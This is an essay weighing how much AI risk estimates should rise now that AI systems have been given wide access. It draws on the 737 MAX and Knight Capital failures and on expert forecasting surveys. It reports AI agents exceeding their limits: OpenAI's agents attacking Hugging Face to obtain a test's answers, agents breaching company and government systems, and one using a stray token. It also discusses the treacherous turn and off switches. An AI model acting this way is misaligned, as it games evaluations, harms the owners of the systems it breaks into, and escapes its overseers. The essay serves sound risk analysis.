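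Some people at Boeing had seen the danger. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and found the result "catastrophic". Six internal documents from 2015 to 2018 mentioned the finding, but the House committee found no sign that anyone had told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had to approve the aircraft. In June 2016 an engineer dismissed a colleague's concern as not a safety matter, "other than the pilot could fight the MCAS input" and end up with the aircraft badly out of balance. The project's chief engineer later said that when he approved MCAS, he hadn't known that it relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly.

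The committee's Democratic staff wrote its report, and Boeing disputes parts of their account. Boeing says it told the FAA about the wider speed range many times, and that FAA staff saw the new version in flight tests. However, an international panel of aviation regulators reached similar conclusions in the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The panel found that Boeing hadn't consistently updated its safety documents as MCAS changed, and that the FAA had "inadequate awareness" of the system. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans to Boeing.

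### Two crashes and an off switch

On 28 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. A third pilot, travelling in the cockpit's spare seat, recognised the problem. On his advice the crew used two switches to cut power to the stabiliser's motor and landed safely. The captain reported several warnings but didn't mention the switches. The next day a different crew flew the same aircraft, and MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

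Nine days after the crash, the FAA ordered an emergency change to the flight manual to tell pilots how to respond to a faulty sensor, but it let the aircraft keep flying. In December the FAA estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the fault. Boeing was working on new software when an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people.

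The Ethiopian crew did use the switches. By then the stabiliser was forcing the nose down, and they had to keep pulling on the control column to stay level. The flight recorder suggests that the power was back on about half a minute before impact, after which MCAS activated again. LeCun has often said that an AI would have an off switch. The MAX had one that worked, but it could help only a crew who understood the problem and acted before the aircraft was too far out of balance.

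Regulators around the world grounded the MAX within days of the second crash, and the FAA was the last to do so. In its review, the FAA (2022) lists three leading safety issues: MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, its repeated commands and how much authority it had over the stabiliser. Boeing changed all three before the aircraft returned to service.

Automation has nevertheless helped make flying very safe. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, calculated that the risk of death on a commercial flight fell from about one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–22, a period that includes both MAX crashes. Some of that improvement came from software that warns pilots of high ground or a nearby aircraft, or stops them from stalling. Better engines, training and air traffic control helped too, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement is due to automation. The Joint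 Authorities Technical Review attributes aviation's safety record to "human capabilities". This seems one-sided, although a human did save the first Lion Air flight. The record is strong evidence that people can safely give software a great deal of authority, provided they keep finding and removing its faults.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a large American stockbroker whose software split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. On the morning of 1 August 2012, while filling 212 small customer orders, the software made over four million trades in 154 stocks in 45 minutes, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings*. Knight lost more than $460 million, which left it close to bankruptcy.

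The fault dated back to 2003, when Knight stopped using one trading function but left its code in place. In 2005 it moved the code that tracked whether this function's orders were complete, and didn't retest the function. In July 2012 Knight installed new software for a stock exchange programme that was about to begin. A technician missed one of eight servers, and nobody checked the work. When the market opened, that server ran the old function, which kept sending orders because it no longer detected when they had been filled.

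Knight also missed its warnings. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* explains that before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that identified an error. Staff generally didn't review these emails because they weren't designed as alerts. Knight had a tool for monitoring its financial risk, but hadn't linked it to the system that sent orders. According to Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, orders therefore didn't stop automatically when the firm passed its own limits.

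American regulators already required such controls. The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, requires brokers to stop orders from reaching an exchange if they would break preset financial limits or look like mistakes. Knight paid $12 million in the first case the SEC brought under the rule, according to Seward & Kissel's *SEC Fines Knight Capital $12 Million in First Ever Market Access Rule*. The rule failed to prevent the loss because nobody had made sure that Knight obeyed it.

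Exchanges' second defence is circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically when prices move too far. American exchanges introduced them after the crash of October 1987. If the S&P 500 share index falls by 7 per cent in a day, trading normally stops for 15 minutes, and if it falls by 20 per cent, the market closes until the next day. Regulators added limits for individual stocks after the "flash crash" of May 2010. Circuit breakers mainly protect other investors, and wouldn't necessarily stop a firm from ruining itself with millions of trades at fairly normal prices. They also depend on the system being able to pause safely, which an aircraft in flight can't do.

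### How far the cases share a pattern

It is tempting to tell all of these stories the same way. People extend a system's authority in small steps, don't repeat the safety review they did for the first one, and tighten the rules after a loss. The cases support this only in part:

| Case | Did authority grow in small steps? | Did anyone repeat the review? | Did tighter rules follow a loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
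| Industrial control | Yes, one connection at a time | Often not, since some connections went unrecorded | Some did, but exposure persists |
| 737 MAX | No, mostly in one large step late in the design | Yes, but with the same omission | Yes |
| Knight Capital | No, the software could always trade | No, Knight didn't retest the old code | The main rule already existed |

The second part is the best supported. In all three cases, people relied on an assumption that had been reasonable, such as that only staff could reach a controller or that retired code would never run. They then changed something that made the assumption false. The MAX shows that repeating a review isn't enough if the reviewers test only what they tested before. A developer could make the same mistake by giving a more capable AI model the same browser the old model had and checking only for the old model's failures.

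### Learning from accidents

Aviation became safe largely because investigators study each crash, publish the causes and get manufacturers to fix every aircraft of the same type. The 737 MAX crashed twice before Boeing fixed it. This method produced the falling death rates Pinker cites, but it works only if enough people survive the early accidents to learn from them.

Near misses can teach the same lesson more cheaply. Suppose a system has a hidden fault, and each time the fault shows itself there is a chance d of disaster. Otherwise it causes a near miss, after which people find and fix the fault with probability r. The chance that they fix it before the first disaster is

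(1 − d)r / [(1 − d)r + d].

| Chance that a failure is a disaster | Fixed after 10% of near misses | After 50% | After all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9% | 33% | 50% |
| 10% | 47% | 82% | 90% |
| 1% | 91% | 98% | 99% |

The formula doesn't include how often the fault shows itself. Making failures rarer is worthwhile because it delays the disaster, but it doesn't make people more likely to learn the lesson first. For that, most failures need to be harmless, and people need to act on them. Lion Air's flight on 28 October was a near miss of this kind, but the next crew never heard about the switches. OpenAI also had one in May 2026, when a team saw an agent on the internet six weeks before the company's agents attacked Hugging Face.

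The usual pattern is therefore tolerable for systems like Knight's, where a failure ruins one company. It is much less tolerable where the first loss could be a catastrophe, because even a 1 per cent chance of missing the lesson may be too high. The formula also understates the risk from AI in one respect, because it assumes that disasters give the same warnings as near misses. A system that behaved well until it could no longer be stopped, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn, would produce no near misses to learn from.

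Aircraft engineers can also guard against hazards before anything has flown, by following the long-standing principle that no single failure should be able to cause a catastrophe. Boeing underrated the hazard on the MAX and so didn't apply the principle properly. Doing so would have prevented both crashes, which suggests that foresight is possible but that somebody independent needs to check the hazard rating.

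### How these cases compare with AI

Private companies held much of this authority, as they do with AI, although thousands of local utilities also run industrial controllers. Boeing and Knight were heavily regulated, but their regulators relied on them to do most of the checking.

The people who loosened control usually wanted to save money or time. A remote connection saves a trip to the pump house. Boeing wanted pilots of earlier 737s to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training, which would have cost airlines money. In 2013 its staff worried that emphasising MCAS as a new function might bring "greater certification and training impact". Knight wanted its software ready for the new exchange programme. AI developers share these ordinary motives.

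Regulators were able to ground every MAX until Boeing had fixed it. Knight could stop its software but not undo all its trades, because the exchanges cancelled only those in six stocks. Industrial controllers are harder to withdraw because, as Umbelino notes, the hardware can stay in service for 20 to 30 years. An AI developer faces much the same problem as Knight, because switching off an agent doesn't undo what it has already done.

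Two crashes made the MAX's faults public, and flight recorders let investigators work out what had happened. Outside researchers often find exposed industrial controllers before anyone is hurt, but then can't find the owner. About 70 per cent of the exposed computers in Censys's count are on consumer and mobile networks, where a researcher may be able to identify only the telephone company, so a warning may never reach the waterworks that needs it.

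## How much should all this raise estimates of AI risk?

Developers and users have given AI systems a great deal of access that careful people once ruled out. Anybody who thought AI was safe because nobody would do this should now think the risk is higher. But there are many other grounds for thinking the risk is low, and access alone doesn't hurt anyone. So how much someone should raise their estimate depends on how much they were relying on human restraint.

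### Did low estimates depend on restraint?

The most detailed evidence on why people disagree comes from an experiment in April and May 2023. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (2024) describes how 11 sceptics and 11 people worried about AI spent eight weeks trying to find out what divided them. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. The worried participants were all experts in the field, suggested by people in the effective altruism movement and by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

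Neither group changed its estimates much. At the start, the median sceptic put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, by 2100 at 0.10 per cent, while the median worried participant put it at 25 per cent. By the end the figures were 0.12 and 20 per cent, and many of those who had changed their estimates didn't attribute the change to the other side's arguments. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main reason they disagreed.

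The sceptics didn't expect AI to stay weak, either. They gave a 90 per cent chance that by 2100 AI would outthink humans in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields, slightly higher than the worried group's 88 per cent. The two groups mainly disagreed about four other things:

- how long AI would take to far surpass humans in everything that matters
- how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction
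- whether killing every human would remain difficult even for an advanced AI
- how well society would respond to the danger.

Only the last of these is close to the argument that nobody would be dumb enough to give AI dangerous capabilities, and it is broader, because a society could foolishly give AI access and still respond well afterwards. A sceptic who relied on the other three has little reason to change their mind now that an agent can log in to websites.

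The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps, but said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their views. One of the most informative questions the groups found was whether METR or a similar organisation would report by 2030 that AI had developed abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown on its own. The attack on Hugging Face is much closer to this than anything the sceptics could have seen in 2023, though it falls short because OpenAI's agents were trying to get the answers to a test. Even so, the institute calculated that answering one of the best questions would, on average, close only about 5 per cent of the gap between the groups.

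Some of the gap was about timing. When the institute asked about the next thousand years, and included huge falls in population or well-being as well as extinction, the sceptics' median was 30 per cent and the worried group's was 40. The sceptics' median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, and the worried group's was 2045. How quickly people have given AI access since 2023 is some evidence against the later date, though access to a browser and a bank card is far less power than the forecasts describe.

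The institute chose these 22 people because they disagreed so strongly, so they don't represent AI researchers in general. Severin Field surveyed a wider group for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 took part. About two-thirds were academics, 16 per cent worked in industry and 9 per cent were safety researchers. The survey defined AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

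| Statement, in brief | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| Technical researchers should worry about catastrophic risks | 77% |
| Advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% |
| People generally overstate the catastrophic risks | 43% |
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% |
| Future AI will be a tool with no goals of its own | 37% |
| People can always turn off an AI that behaves badly | 35% |

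None of these statements is about whether people would give AI dangerous access. The last is LeCun's off-switch argument, and barely a third agreed with it. Anyone who thinks AGI is far away, or that AI will have no goals, can consider the risk low without trusting developers to be careful.

Field found that the answers fell into two clusters, one treating AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. Among people who knew a fair amount about scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15 per cent thought people could always turn AI off, compared with 41 per cent of everyone else. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research.

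That may be part of it, but people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety, and were perhaps more likely to answer the email. The correlations are also weak. Familiarity with one central idea, that systems with very different goals will tend to seek the same things, such as self-preservation, had a correlation of −0.23 with the view that people overstate the risks, which accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation. Field also gave participants a short passage to read, usually a warning about AI or technology, and it hardly changed anyone's answers.

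Some prominent sceptics were unmoved by the incidents of 2026. *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (Lehmann, 2026) is an October interview about what the rogue agents did and didn't show, in which Kaplan still thought the doomers were wrong. In *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, Sinha (2026) called the reaction a "panic over rogue synthetic minds" and blamed misleading metaphors. These sceptics may have refused to update when they should have, but their continued confidence suggests that it didn't depend on AI staying contained.

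### AI as a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is the most developed case for low estimates. The Knight First Amendment Institute published it in April 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" because they consider it comparable to electricity or the internet, and they expect it to transform the economy over decades. They accept that AI will keep getting more capable, but they deny that capability automatically brings power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. They think people can keep even very capable systems from gaining enough power to cause a catastrophe.

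They expect this partly because organisations adopt AI slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier looked at about 50 uses of software to predict people's behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most still used simple statistical methods that were decades old. Newer methods can fail in ways that testing misses. A tool for detecting sepsis seemed accurate in testing but missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it. It had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which in the test data was a sign that the doctor already suspected sepsis.

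They also think that people argue too much about two kinds of control, aligning the model and having a person approve everything it does. They predicted that requiring approval would often reduce the human to "a rubber stamp", which fairly describes someone who approves 97 per cent of Claude Code's requests. Between these extremes they list auditing, monitoring, automatic cut-offs, reversible actions and the security principle of least privilege, under which each program gets only the access its task requires. Railway's 48-hour window for undoing deletions makes those actions reversible, and it would have spared PocketOS a weekend of disruption.

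This case doesn't need developers to keep AI offline, so most of it still holds despite what has happened since 2021. But one step does depend on restraint. Narayanan and Kapoor write that a system would have to prove itself in less critical settings long before it was "granted access to consequential decisions." For example, nobody would ever give a more important job to a robot that stole paper clips because it was told to hurry.

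A hospital would probably be slow and careful in choosing an AI to prescribe drugs, but the agent at PocketOS got its access through a stray token. An organisation can adopt a general-purpose agent for its least important task, and the agent can then reach anything the organisation has failed to secure. Careful adoption doesn't limit access that nobody knows they are giving. Least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task requires, would limit it, but it's unclear how many people will apply it when connecting everything is more convenient.

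Narayanan and Kapoor expect markets and regulators to punish carelessness. Their example is self-driving cars, where Waymo was cautious and came to lead the industry, while Cruise moved faster, lost its licence and fell behind. They admit that social media went differently, because the effects of a news feed are much harder to prove than those of a car crash. AI agents seem to fall somewhere in between. Everyone could see what had happened at PocketOS, but Medicare's operators learned of their breach only because OpenAI told them. The essay also doesn't discuss military AI, so it gives no reason to worry less about autonomous weapons.

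A much-disputed part of the essay predicts that AI won't do much better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If the prediction about persuasion is right, a superintelligence could not simply talk Alice or any other gatekeeper into helping it. *AI is not normal technology*, a critique from 2026, expects both predictions to prove false, though it grants that the essay is probably closer to right than wrong about how much the labour market will change by 2035.

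Narayanan has since been clearer about when his view would stop applying. In a talk published on 13 July 2026, three days before Hugging Face disclosed its breach, he said the framework holds "unless and until" something breaks the pattern. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) gives the example of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build even better ones. He takes this seriously but said he wasn't particularly losing sleep over it. He was still arguing for his view in October, in The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn’t Power* (2026).

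The main disagreement is now about whether such a break will come, and giving an agent access to email is very weak evidence either way. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) were puzzled when people moved towards their view because one new model, GPT-5, had disappointed them. They asked how reliable anyone's evidence could be if a single product changed it so much. The same warning applies to anyone who moves far in the other direction after one bad July.

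### Alignment, off switches and defenders

Someone may expect AI systems to have plenty of access and to use it well. Today's models mostly use their access well, and companies have a commercial reason to keep it that way.

Bengio answers that safety and profit sometimes conflict, as they did with thalidomide, the drug that caused severe birth defects before regulators tightened the rules. He adds that because the risks are uncertain, developers can easily convince themselves that they will find a good enough solution in time. *AI #185* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that alignment was not keeping pace with rapidly growing abilities, and that it was quickly becoming harder to monitor what models are doing. He has access to evidence that outsiders don't, and no obvious commercial reason to say this about his own company's products. The hope that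 models will be aligned well enough is still reasonable for the agents people use today, but it now depends on how well training works and depends little on human common sense.

A second hope is that people can take access away again, and they often can. OpenAI switched off browsing in 2023 and cut its research agents off from the live internet in 2026. Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2* describes an AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced after the Hugging Face attack to deal with models that escape their safeguards. Such a law could help by settling in advance who must act. But an off switch is useful only if somebody notices the problem in time, which OpenAI didn't in July, and it doesn't work on models whose weights are public.

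Finally, defenders can use AI too. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that giving defenders powerful tools often improves their position, because they can find and fix flaws in their own systems before an attack. They would rather put the main protections in the systems attackers target than inside the model. A request for a persuasive email doesn't show whether its purpose is marketing or fraud, but an email filter can look for suspicious patterns. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) similarly warns that governments may focus on restricting models and neglect repairing vulnerable systems.

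This is a good reason to expect fewer disasters from hacking, where a defender can fix a flaw permanently. But it is hard to reconcile with the claim about slow adoption. If hospitals and waterworks take decades to adopt AI for important work, they may also be slow to adopt it for defence, while criminals can use it without a regulator's approval. Biological attacks are even harder to defend against, because the human immune system can't be updated like software, so Narayanan and Kapoor would instead screen the people who buy the materials for a weapon.

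### A rough calculation

It helps to split the risk into three parts. Let *a* be the chance that people give a capable AI system dangerous access. Let *h* be the chance that, given this access, somebody misuses the system or it turns out to be misaligned in a way that threatens a catastrophe. Let *n* be the chance that nobody then stops it in time. The risk is

a × h × n.

Someone who thought there was only a 1 per cent chance that people would grant the access, and who puts each of the other two chances at 10 per cent, would estimate the risk at 0.01 per cent. If they raise the chance of access to 90 per cent and change nothing else, their estimate becomes 0.9 per cent, 90 times as high. Someone who expected the access all along should not change their estimate.

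| Starting view | a | h | n | Risk before | Risk with a at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People will almost certainly refuse | 1% | 10% | 10% | 0.01% | 0.9% |
| They might go either way | 50% | 10% | 10% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| They will agree, but AI will be well aligned | 90% | 0.1% | 10% | 0.009% | 0.009% |
| They will agree, and the rest looks bad too | 90% | 50% | 50% | 22.5% | 22.5% |

The numbers are only illustrations. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) divides the risk into four probabilities and calls estimating them "a daunting task". Its stylised scenarios have to accommodate experts whose guesses of the overall risk run from zero (LeCun) to nearly 100 per cent (Yudkowsky). *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) explains that such estimates have no historical data or standard method to rely on. Splitting a risk into parts can also mislead, because adding a fourth condition with a 10 per cent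 chance cuts the answer to a tenth of what it was, even if nobody has learned anything new.

The formula still puts an upper limit on how much this one assumption can matter. Since *a* can't exceed 1, losing faith in human restraint can multiply an estimate by at most 1/*a*. Someone who put the chance of access at 50 per cent can at most double their estimate. The median sceptic in the 2023 experiment could go from 0.12 to 20 per cent on this ground alone only if they had put the chance of dangerous access at 0.6 per cent or less. Few sceptics can have put it that low, given how much of their disagreement was about other things.

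*a* probably hasn't reached 90 per cent either. Developers have given AI access to browsers, computers and payments, but the United States and China still say that humans must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Whether a browser counts as dangerous access depends on the model using it. It plainly didn't for GPT-3 in 2021, but it probably does for a model that can break into well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

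The other two factors should change too. If only reckless people would grant an AI dangerous access, *h* should be high, because they would choose and supervise badly. When careful companies also grant it, after testing, the average case is less dangerous. If *h* fell from 10 to 2 per cent as *a* rose to 90, the first sceptic's estimate would end at 0.18 per cent instead of 0.9. But the incidents of 2026 are evidence for a higher *n*, because OpenAI and Anthropic were slow to notice what their agents had done. Doubling *n* to 20 per cent, with *h* back at 10, gives 1.8 per cent. Somebody who had counted on developers both to withhold access and to contain their systems therefore has two reasons to raise their estimate.

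### Years without a catastrophe

Letting AI browse the web was supposedly dumb, but language models have been doing it since December 2021 and no AI agent has caused a catastrophe. This ought to lower estimates of AI risk at least a little.

How much it counts for depends on what it is meant to refute. Suppose somebody gives even odds to two possibilities, that AI systems with this kind of access are harmless, or that they carry some fixed risk of catastrophe every year. After five quiet years, the chance they should give to the second possibility is as follows:

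| If AI systems are dangerous, how dangerous? | Before | After five quiet years |
|---|---|---|
| 50% risk of catastrophe a year | 50% | 3% |
| 20% a year | 50% | 25% |
| 5% a year | 50% | 44% |
| 1% a year | 50% | 49% |
| No risk until systems are much more capable | 50% | 50% |

Five years overstates the length of the test, since few people had agents that could act for them until 2025. Still, the absence of a disaster in that time is strong evidence against the idea that connecting any language model to the internet quickly leads to one, though hardly anyone believed that, even among WebGPT's critics.

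Counting sessions instead of years makes the record look better than it is. If people have run 100 million sessions without a catastrophe, the chance of one per session is probably below three in 100 million. But if people then run a billion sessions in a year, a risk just under that limit would mean nearly 30 catastrophes, so the record doesn't rule out a high yearly risk. The sessions also aren't independent tests, because millions of people use copies of the same few models. A fault that appears only in rare conditions won't show up in any of their sessions until those conditions arise.

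The last row of the table describes what most worried experts believe. The quiet years aren't evidence for or against that view, because both sides predicted them. Narayanan and Kapoor did so because they think AI is a normal technology, and Bostrom did so because a treacherous turn would come late.

The models' behaviour is more informative than the absence of a disaster. The worried group in the 2023 experiment said they would be reassured if AI kept improving until 2030 without showing abilities like copying itself and avoiding shutdown. So far the trend is not very reassuring. In 2024 Claude's mishaps while using a computer were merely comic, but two years later agents were breaking into the systems of companies and governments. None of these incidents was a catastrophe, but the harm has grown along with the abilities, so the early years are a poor guide to the later ones.

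The best evidence on the other side is that today's models seem good-natured. In November, Patel (2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*) hosted a discussion between Daniel Kokotajlo, who puts the chance of AI surpassing every human expert before 2029 at more than half, and Ege Erdil, who puts it at about 20 per cent. They disagreed about how well such systems would treat people, and about how much it matters that today's AIs "seem to be pretty nice". It must matter somewhat, because developers will probably train the next models in broadly similar ways, and hostility in current models would be alarming. But people have only seen how these models behave while somebody can still switch them off.
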